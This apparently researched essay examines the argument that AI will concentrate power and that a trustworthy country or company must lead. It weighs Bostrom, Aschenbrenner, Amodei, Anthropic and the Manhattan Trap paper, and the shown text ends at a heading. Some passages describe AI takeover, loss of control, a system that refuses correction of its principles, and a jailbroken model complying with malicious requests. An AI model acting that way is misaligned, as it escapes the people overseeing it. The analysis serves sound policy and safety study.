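# The argument that AI will concentrate power anyway, so a trustworthy actor must win

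## What the argument says, premise by premise

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may give one company, government or coalition more power than anyone has held before. Many people who study this prospect want to prevent it by keeping AI capability widely distributed. Others think someone will become dominant anyway, so they focus on who it should be. They usually want the United States, or a group of democracies, to get there before China, but a company that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same argument.

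The view has reached governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an American narrative in which a race with China is already under way. It cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

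The full argument has five premises. In them, a "lead" is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually counted in months of progress, and the "favoured actor" is the government, coalition or company the speaker wants in front.

1. A lead in AI compounds.
2. Rivals cannot catch up with the leader, or stop it, in time.
3. No agreement will prevent this.
4. The candidates differ in how they would use the power, and support can change who wins.
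5. The favoured actor would still use the power well after winning.

The conclusion is that the right strategy is to back the favoured actor rather than to keep AI capability and control spread among many actors so that none can dominate.

Advocates rarely lay out every step. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz says two 2024 essays did the most to spread the American version. One was by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the other was by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee.

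### The basic terms

Both camps worry about power concentration, in which a very small group can decide a society's course and nobody can remove or resist it. The usual route to it in this literature is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could defeat or dominate everyone else combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A group that could beat each rival separately, but not all of them together, would not have one. Ordinary superiority falls well short of this standard. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the governments it wanted.

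An outcome is unipolar if one actor dominates and multipolar if several actors hold enough power to check each other. A unipolar outcome is like a town with one employer instead of five. A worker who falls out with the only employer has to move away.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better, much as a machinist uses a lathe to cut the parts for a more precise lathe. Increasing returns means that each addition to an actor's resources makes the next addition easier to get, so the largest actor grows fastest. Messaging apps grow this way because people join the one their friends already use.

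Self-improvement does not by itself widen a lead. If two savers have £200 and £100 in accounts that pay the same compound interest, the richer saver stays exactly twice as rich. The ratio widens only if the larger account earns a higher rate. So premise 1 requires either increasing returns or growth so fast that a constant lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap in ability.

Dispersal also differs from diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to other developers and countries, which happens whether or not anyone plans it. Dispersal is a deliberate policy, like using competition law to stop one supermarket chain from buying all the others. It has its own risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, notes that wide diffusion raises the question of whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities, and concludes that neither concentration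 nor diffusion is automatically safe. Having many actors is therefore not enough, because dispersal depends on their being able to hold each other back in practice.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

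Good was sure only of that conditional step. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also said the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a proviso the writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *The coming technological singularity*. Good's argument involves one machine and no rivals. It lends some support to premise 1 and none to the others.

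In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody has reason to follow and enforce. Bostrom found such an order attractive because it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot. The danger, he wrote, is that "all the eggs are in one basket". A bad singleton would not lose ground to competitors or people to emigration, as a badly run state can today, and it would have no better-run neighbours to offer a model for reform.

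In that paper, one route to a singleton is for someone to gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and use it to stop others from catching up. *Superintelligence* examines this route in detail. The main variable is the speed of the takeoff, Bostrom's term for the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. If the takeoff takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side. At speeds in between, either can happen.

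Bostrom estimated how large a lead is likely to be by looking at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The second country developed each technology between one and sixty months after the first. Those gaps fall between the length of a fast takeoff and that of a slow one.

A modest lead can still be decisive if progress speeds up along the way, as Bostrom shows with an example. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the system drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A second project starts six months later. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower's system starts driving most of its own improvement only in month 15, so for three months the leader has a superintelligence while its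 rival has not yet begun to accelerate. Both projects follow the same path, so the leader's advantage comes only from starting six months earlier.

He gave further reasons to expect one project to pull away. Followers normally benefit from the leader's ideas, but if they fall too far behind, they may be unable to apply the leader's methods. A leader that far ahead may also prevent leaks or sabotage competitors. And a project run by AI systems has no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe.

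Bostrom also gives specific reasons for doubt. Laggards can benefit from imitation and from espionage, and espionage sped up several of the programmes in his sample. Seeing that something works encourages others to build it. A government can tax, seize or break up a leading firm. He thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a faster one but did not rule it out. Even an actor with a decisive advantage may decline to use it. The United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, partly because the human and political consequences would have been almost unthinkable. Conspirators also have reason to fear each other, because if sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Bostrom expected these deterrents to weaken as technology makes domination easier,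 and he thought that a single AI agent would not have the conspirators' problem.

In a guest note to Katja Grace's online reading group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than everyone else together. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to the idea that a single laboratory could take over. It is weaker against a superpower, since a country with a quarter of world output needs only a threefold rise to match everyone else. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* later argued that a decisive lead is possible even without a sudden jump, while granting that the Industrial Revolution produced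 no such lead, because it concentrated power in a few nations that kept each other in check.

### Why premises 1 to 3 do not yield the conclusion

Even if the first three premises are true and one actor is going to dominate, it does not yet follow that anybody should back a candidate. The candidates might all rule equally badly, or support might not change who wins. Premise 4 rules out both possibilities. The argument also needs premise 5 because a difference in character matters little if it disappears after victory.

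*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) draws a related distinction between self-interested and moral reasons for a nation to race. It identifies four assumptions behind the self-interested case: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and some other actor is racing or will race. Any government, trustworthy or not, could adopt these assumptions. The moral case also requires the claim that the actor's victory would be much better for the world. The argument for a trustworthy winner depends on this further claim, so it needs more support than the case for national advantage.

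Beyond its five premises, the argument tacitly assumes that the benefits of backing a winner outweigh the harm from accidents and conflict. Mateusz formulates a version of this assumption for the United States, in which an all-out effort remains the country's best option even if rivals respond with hostility. Rendall and colleagues list what could go wrong: a rival may overtake the country that started the race, the race may set off a war, or haste may lead developers to build systems that nobody can control. The last would defeat the plan, since an actor that cannot control its AI has not won anything. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find that people who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate generally assume that its operators will be able to control it.

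An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on this premise. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the favoured actor wins and 40 if its rival does, and each is equally likely to win. The expected value is 70. Support that raises the favoured actor's chance to 60 percent raises it to 76. But if that support also makes everyone move faster and adds a risk of a disaster worth 0, an added risk of about 8 percent cancels the gain. For someone who values the rival's victory at 0 instead of 40, the added risk can be almost 17 percent before it cancels the gain. If victory corrupts the favoured actor until its rule is also worth only 40, no added risk is worth taking.

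The case for racing also depends on how the rival reacts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma. Two actors get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while one that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each actor then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. But if both sides lose 2 points whenever anybody races, to account for accidents and war, racing alone yields 2, which is less than the 3 for joint restraint, so racing makes sense only against a rival who races. The deduction of 2 is arbitrary, but it illustrates their objection. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible.

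### Three senses of "inevitable"

People who defend premises 1 to 3 often call the concentration of power inevitable. "Inevitable" can mean at least three things here, and they support very different strategies.

In its strongest sense, the claim that AI will concentrate power anyway means that the economics of the technology force this outcome, whatever anyone decides. Applied to technology in general, this is strong technological determinism, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes as the view that technological development follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. The paper's main criticism is that this view understates how much institutions and interests shape what gets built.

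A weaker claim is that people could stop it but nobody will. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind described a mechanism behind such predictions. He said that once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose their resources to the fitter group. That pressure is real, but it comes from competition, so an agreement that the competitors could enforce would relieve it. Premise 3 implies that there will be no such agreement. This is a prediction about politics, and facts about computer chips or learning algorithms can't establish it alone.

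In the weakest sense, the outcome is merely likely. Careful writers often claim no more than this. Bostrom called the eventual arrival of a singleton "more likely true than not". MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), write that countries or companies at the technological frontier "could" convert a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. Others don't hedge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes compounding advantages that "systematically eliminate competition over time".

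An argument can shift from the weakest sense to the strongest without new evidence and without anyone noticing. It starts from the judgement that one actor will probably dominate, and the "probably" is dropped for planning purposes. If one actor will dominate, then efforts at dispersal will fail. The next claims are that they cannot succeed and that nobody should spend money on them. Bostrom's estimate is especially easy to misuse like this, because his singleton could be a world republic that states create by treaty. Someone who cites it to show that a single AI developer must win treats a probable outcome as certain and assumes that the singleton would be an AI developer.

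*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses treated further development as unavoidable, and one said the genie was out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued from a similar belief that attempts to pause or curb AI were not feasible. He was treating a forecast about people's behavior as a limit on what law can do, though the transcripts cannot prove that the witnesses persuaded him.

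How much to stake on a favoured actor also depends on which sense of the word is meant. If the technology forces concentration, money spent on dispersing power is wasted. If the claim is only that nobody will stop it, the forecast depends on choices that governments and companies have yet to make, which effort could change. If concentration is merely likely, say at 60 percent, there is a 40 percent chance that several strong powers will remain, and a country that has spent years trying to dominate the others will have to live with them.

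## The case for making sure a trustworthy actor leads

The best-known case for a trustworthy leader is that the United States and its democratic allies should lead. Some people in the industry make a related case for a careful company, arguing that its example and research would make everybody's AI safer. A third argument is that if AI lets almost anyone build a weapon that kills millions, somebody has to be able to deny them access, and that takes more power than others have.

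### The essays of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for American leadership in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He started with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition needed only 100 hours of ground fighting to destroy an Iraqi army of about the same size that had had ample time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

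He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a country two or three years behind would be as outmatched as Iraq was in the Gulf War. He expected the gap to be wide enough to defeat nuclear deterrence as well. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed speed. If AI only doubled the pace of military research, a two-year lead would equal four years of ordinary progress, a far smaller gap than in the Gulf War.

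Aschenbrenner feared an authoritarian victory mainly because it might never end. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup, but robots programmed to obey one leader would do neither. He wrote that he believed in democracy because he did not know what the right values were, and that people should trust in experiment, competition and the correction of errors. His argument therefore does not depend on American values being superior. It is a serious argument against any ruler whom nobody can remove, including an American one.

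His other main argument was about safety. Developers might have to pause for six months in the middle of the transition to superintelligence to make sure they could control their systems, or they might have to move much of their computing power from building more capable AI to safety research. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one only two months ahead would fall four months behind, so in practice it would not pause. Aschenbrenner called using the lead for safety "cashing in" part of it.

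Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty with China fanciful. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. Complete disarmament would be less stable, since the first country to build a few bombs in secret could threaten everybody else. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret AI programme would give a country a similar advantage. He wanted to negotiate only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would then promise China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. China would have little choice but to accept, and no way of holding the United States to the promise.

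Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the same year, is mostly about the good AI could do, but it also proposes a strategy Amodei called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, beginning with control of the supply chain. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, quotes this central passage in *The Hopium Wars*. Readers have disagreed about how ambitious the strategy is. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*, which admires the essay, describes a future that might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. A temporary advantage is much less than that, and it is worth having only if the coalition can turn it into a lasting one.

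In early 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, in its *CEO Speaker Series*, that whoever establishes dominance in AI "will have military and economic dominance everywhere". He supported talks with China but doubted they would work. He found it hard to imagine two sides slowing down significantly in a race for something so valuable. He thought they might agree on narrow measures if strong evidence appeared that AI systems were about to act against human interests.

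### From countermeasures to a runaway advantage

Amodei set out the reasoning more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks how a national security adviser should assess a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", some 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and about ten times as fast as a human. One worry is that these workers have dangerous aims, and another is that they follow orders and a government or company uses them to seize power.

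He names four tools for doing so. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat armies and follow citizens. AI surveillance could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Personalised propaganda could shape people's opinions over years. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could work out how best to combine the other three. Present-day autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but these tools would not.

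One objection is that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-equipped conqueror. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He argues that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence, though he does not claim that it will fail.

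The second objection is that countries could build countermeasures, such as their own drones to fight enemy drones and better cyberdefence to match better cyberattacks. Amodei answers that these countermeasures would work only for a country with comparably powerful AI. He adds that recursive self-improvement might prevent countries from keeping roughly equal AI, by letting the leader extend its lead until others struggle to catch up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was already doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Amodei concludes from the risk of a runaway advantage that the world must make sure "it is not an authoritarian country that gets to this loop first".

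This conclusion is weaker than it may look. It would hold if a democracy got there first, but also if several countries arrived together or nobody arrived at all. Amodei rules out the last possibility near the end of the essay. He calls stopping the technology untenable, because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple and because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. (By November 2026 he favoured slowing down, though still not stopping.)

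Amodei also argues against settling for a balance of power. Even if several blocs had powerful AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This is a real problem for proposals to protect people by dispersing power among states, because a balance between governments does little for people living under a repressive one. A democratic lead would help them only if the democracies acted on it. Amodei thinks a coalition of democracies with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, a role that goes well beyond self-defence.

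Amodei then ranks the actors he worries about, from most to least dangerous:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. The new tools need so few operators that a government might get round the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens.
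3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. Most cannot build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, but they could seize the machines that run them.
4. AI companies. They have the expertise and reach up to hundreds of millions of users, but they lack the legitimacy and the infrastructure of a state.

So democracies, which he wants to arm, come second on his own list. He compares them to an immune system, which fights disease but sometimes attacks the body, and he wants limits on how they use AI. His rule is that they should use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge because a country like Ukraine may need them to survive. He worries that too few people would have their "fingers on the button",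 and he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, and close scrutiny of AI companies and their ties to government.

This makes the argument easier to defend than a simple call to win. Amodei needs only to show that a democracy under such limits is less dangerous than an autocracy without them. But the limits have to hold, and most do not exist yet.

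### A lead of one to two years, with no finish line

*2028* (2026), which Amodei's company Anthropic published in May, describes two possible states of the competition between the United States and China in 2028. In one, democracies are 12 to 24 months ahead in frontier capabilities and set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese developers have caught up with or overtaken them, largely by using American chips, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. Anthropic argues that the first outcome, which it wants, is within reach if the United States tightens its export controls on chips and stops "distillation attacks", in which developers train their own models on the outputs of American ones.

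One reason for a trustworthy actor to lead is to get dangerous capabilities first. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had access. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The lead gave defenders time to fix weaknesses before others could exploit them.

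The lead is also supposed to make AI development safer. When competitors are evenly matched, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would ease the pressure on both companies and governments. Anthropic adds that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. This is less obvious, because a country that is far behind may see little reason to accept rules that would keep it there.

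Anthropic also offers evidence that Chinese developers take less care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common technique for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. These large differences support the premise that it matters who leads. But they concern the habits of companies, and are much weaker evidence of how either government would behave if it dominated the world.

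Anthropic objects to calling the competition a race, because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: building the most capable models, adopting AI at home, spreading one's technology abroad, and keeping society stable through the economic upheaval. Model capability matters most, but a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead if it adopted them faster. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to reach a point where it had clearly won and could offer terms. Anthropic thinks that point may never come, in which case democracies would have to keep up the effort indefinitely.

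The same paper also argues that an advantage in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead. Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for the United States. These claims are partly in tension with the rejection of a finish line. If a lead compounds until nobody can catch up, there is a finish line after all. If it does not, China will reach each new capability one or two years after the United States, and the lead will only delay an authoritarian government's access to powerful AI. That delay would still achieve some of what Anthropic wants, because a year is a long time for patching software or agreeing on standards, but it would not prevent automated repression inside China.

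### A coalition that outsiders want to join

A lead in AI may be temporary, so it has to be converted into something more lasting. Amodei proposed a way to do this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In section 5, he compares a nation that faces powerful AI with none of its own, or with AI three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He concludes that democracies should form a coalition and keep making it more attractive to be inside and less attractive to be outside.

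Members of the coalition Amodei imagines would share chips and chip-making machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, so that companies would not face different ones in every country, and defend each other against AI-enabled attacks. They would spread the economic benefits among themselves, for instance by aligning how they approve new medicines, and help each other through job losses. In return, every member would have to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it did not, the members would still be in the best position to contain the regimes that stayed out.

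The idea resembles a trade bloc, whose neighbours adopt its product standards because they want to sell there. One complaint about the national version is that people in most of the world get no say in whether the United States should lead them. This plan addresses this by at least letting their governments join.

Amodei describes coordination among sovereign states, and his outline includes no common body that could overrule the strongest member. The other members' influence over it would therefore depend on what they could withhold. Some could withhold a good deal. Anthropic's own account of the chip industry credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands alongside American ones, and without them the United States could not make the most advanced chips. A member that only buys AI services would have much less influence. The coalition would therefore spread power among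 several countries if its members had leverage like the chip suppliers', but concentrate it in one if they were mostly customers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, also wants democracies to build together, for a more practical reason. Its researchers modelled the cost of a data centre and found that a year's delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on servers. Most of the money goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, so only very large subsidies make much difference. They conclude that building enough data centres is too big a job for any one democracy, including the United States. This is a good reason for democracies to pool their land, electricity and capital. Whether they should also keep others out depends on the security argument.

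### A careful company at the frontier

A company can reason about itself in much the same way. If powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, the company should be among those who build it. Tegmark criticizes people in AI safety who call superintelligence inevitable and conclude that their own group should build it, but there is a sensible argument behind their position. A careful developer at the frontier can hold back a finished model for further tests without falling behind, as long as its lead lasts. It can also show competitors that a safety measure is compatible with a good product, which a critic outside the industry cannot easily do.

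Amodei said in his talk at CFR that Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. The delay had commercial costs, he said, which is evidence that a company will sometimes give up an advantage for safety. But OpenAI released ChatGPT shortly after Anthropic chose to wait, and that launch set off the boom anyway, so one company's restraint did not hold back the field.

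His other example was the responsible scaling policy, a commitment to tighten security and safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic was the first to publish one, and he said the other companies followed within a few months. The timing fits his claim that Anthropic set the example, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that companies under the same regulatory pressure might have adopted similar policies on their own.

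Amodei calls the general strategy a "Race to the Top". He explained it again in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use something like market forces to spread them. He denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. Many recruits have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect, and competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

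He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company in second or third place still has some influence, but less. Anthropic therefore has a reason to stay at or near the front, even though doing so works against the safety the strategy is meant to promote. Dubach notes that five years after its founding, Anthropic was valued at $380 billion and was one of the most aggressive companies in scaling up AI. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Amodei admits the company struggles to reconcile safety with profits.

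The right way to test the strategy is to compare the actual world with one in which Anthropic did not exist. Amodei accepts this test and believes the company passes it, because the risk depends on how developers build AI, which Anthropic can change. But nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. If a competitor copied a technique from Anthropic's published work, that is fairly direct evidence in favour of the strategy. It is much harder to estimate how many months sooner dangerous systems will arrive because one more well-funded company was competing to build them.

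The race to the top is also hard to reconcile with the premise that one actor will pull away from everyone else. It depends on rivals competing for the same staff and customers, and Amodei introduces it as an approach for a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. A company far enough ahead would no longer need to copy its competitors, so their good practices would hardly matter. The careful company would then have to be the leader itself, which is the version of the argument that Amodei rejects. In an interview reported by Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, he also said that the heads of technology companies, himself included, should make fewer of the decisions about AI's future.

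The argument for a trustworthy company leading therefore rests partly on the argument for a trustworthy country leading. Amodei gives several reasons against pausing AI development, including AI's benefits, his belief that people can build it safely, and his view that the world must not let authoritarian states build it first. Someone who rejected that last view would have a stronger case for asking every company, including the careful ones, to stop.

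### Weapons that somebody must be able to withhold

The argument from dangerous weapons does not depend on anyone's view of China. Amodei makes its first step in an earlier part of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he argues that the few people who can now make and release a plague are highly trained, usually have good careers and a lot to lose, and almost never want to kill at random. People who do want to usually lack the skill, and an AI system that guided anyone through the process would remove that obstacle. Defence would be slower, because a pathogen spreads on its own while governments have to organise vaccines and treatment for millions. The danger also comes from states. Aschenbrenner suggested that North Korea's biological weapons programme may be limited mainly by the abilities of a small circle of scientists, a limit that superintelligence would remove.

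The more people who have such a weapon, the more likely it is that somebody will use it. Suppose each holder has a one in a thousand chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance that somebody uses it that year is about 1 percent. With a thousand holders, it is 63 percent. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any small risk per person. If there is no good defence, safety depends on keeping the number of holders low, and somebody has to do that before the capability spreads. The enforcer must be able to find people building dangerous systems and stop them, even when they resist, and would probably also need better AI than they have.

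Some people conclude that a very powerful actor is necessary and should be a trustworthy one. They can add that life in such a world need not be miserable. If AI makes goods and services extremely cheap, a few people at the top could give everyone a comfortable life at almost no cost to themselves, and only some of them would need to be willing. But everyone else would depend on generosity they could not enforce.

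A good reply to the step from enforcement to dominance is that an agency can have the power to block a dangerous AI model without having the power to defeat an army or cancel an election. Amodei himself proposes a limited power of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The US government would be able to stop a model's release after tests by a qualified third party, but only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Safeguards would protect companies from political favouritism. He models the scheme on the agency that certifies aircraft, which has considerable power over what may fly but very little outside that area.

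*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) extends the idea to the international level, proposing an agency and a treaty modelled on the nuclear inspection agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Frontier AI depends on large, expensive and visible data centres and on chips from a concentrated supply chain, so international regulators could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Governments could also act outside AI. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. A law requiring such companies to screen orders would hinder attackers without giving anyone much power over others.

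But limited enforcement gets harder over time. Amodei told the CFR audience that the cost of producing a given level of AI falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $1 million in five years. Thousands of organisations could then afford to build what only the largest can build today, so supervising ten companies would no longer be enough. The enforcer would need greater powers, either to watch far more people or to control chips much more tightly. This is the best reason to doubt that a modest agency would be enough permanently. How much it matters depends on whether societies can use the intervening years to build defences, such as screened DNA orders and faster vaccines.

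An agency also cannot simply overrule a powerful state that refuses inspection. Aschenbrenner argued that nuclear non-proliferation ultimately depended on American military power, and he wanted AI controls to work the same way. But when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the United States had a military rival in the Soviet Union, and the two countries backed the treaty together because neither wanted more nuclear powers. Several strong states can therefore restrict a weapon jointly while still checking each other's power. The treaty has serious gaps, as North Korea's bomb shows. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, four more than the treaty recognises but far fewer than could have built them.

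## The case against backing any winner

Opponents of backing a winner disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some accept that superintelligence would let its first owner dominate everybody else, and for that reason think nobody should race to build it. A second group believes that people and governments behave well largely because others can stand up to them, so any dominant actor would be dangerous. A third group objects that the companies and officials who name the trustworthy actor have no authority to choose one, and tend to choose themselves. These views can conflict, since someone who fears a monopoly may see three competing AI projects as a safeguard, while someone who fears a race would see them as a disaster.

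### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine what else follows from two assumptions in the case for racing, without arguing that either is true. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, its abilities would have to jump too quickly for rivals to keep pace, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a state that races must get past three dangers in turn: war, loss of control over the AI, and a seizure of power at home.

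The danger of war begins before either country has built superintelligence. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, the Chinese government would have good reason to stop it in time, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman identify three ways the United States might avoid such an attack, and find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat. The United States might conceal its progress, but a project needing so much electricity and so many chips and researchers would be very hard to hide. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but this would happen only in a very close race, without the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted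 to use for safety work. Preventing China from stealing the results would also give it more reason to attack, while failing to prevent the theft would let it keep up.

This part of the argument assumes that governments have a lot of foresight. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves. They also describe how a war could start by mistake. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they cannot reliably measure AI, so both sides in a crisis could believe they would win. Faster weapons would also leave less time to think, which might tempt a government to let machines decide when to launch.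 This seems the more plausible route to war because it does not require anyone to understand superintelligence in advance.

A country that avoids war could still lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman take no view on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it is both more likely and worse if the system is powerful enough to give a decisive advantage. To defeat every other army and every other AI system, it would have to improve extremely fast, probably by automating AI research, and its makers would have little time to check that their methods of control still worked. Losing control would also be worse because a system able to overwhelm the armed forces of China and Russia could overwhelm those of the United States. A large lead would allow time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argued, but using that time would also give a frightened rival longer to attack or steal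 the technology, so more caution about control would raise the risk of war.

Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it, whether at a company or in the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. They could use the system to defeat any troops the president sent to seize the data centres, and they could refuse an order from Congress to hand it over. Elections and courts would survive only as long as the operators let them. The operators might well do so, but the country could no longer force them to. This is the most awkward of the dangers for people who want America to win in order to save democracy, because it would result from winning. Katzke and Futerman add that a project in a race would have to be quick and secret, so the public would have no say in how it was set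 up.

Two things could prevent AI from concentrating power. AI might advance slowly, with many groups controlling it, so that no new generation of systems could overpower all the existing ones. Or developers might build a system that refuses unconstitutional orders, as a soldier should refuse illegal ones. But if the designers got the system's principles wrong, nobody could correct it, because it would also refuse orders to give those principles up.

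The dangers come one after another, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. If, purely for illustration, a country had an 80 percent chance of getting past each danger, it would get past all three only about half the time.

### If a rival races anyway

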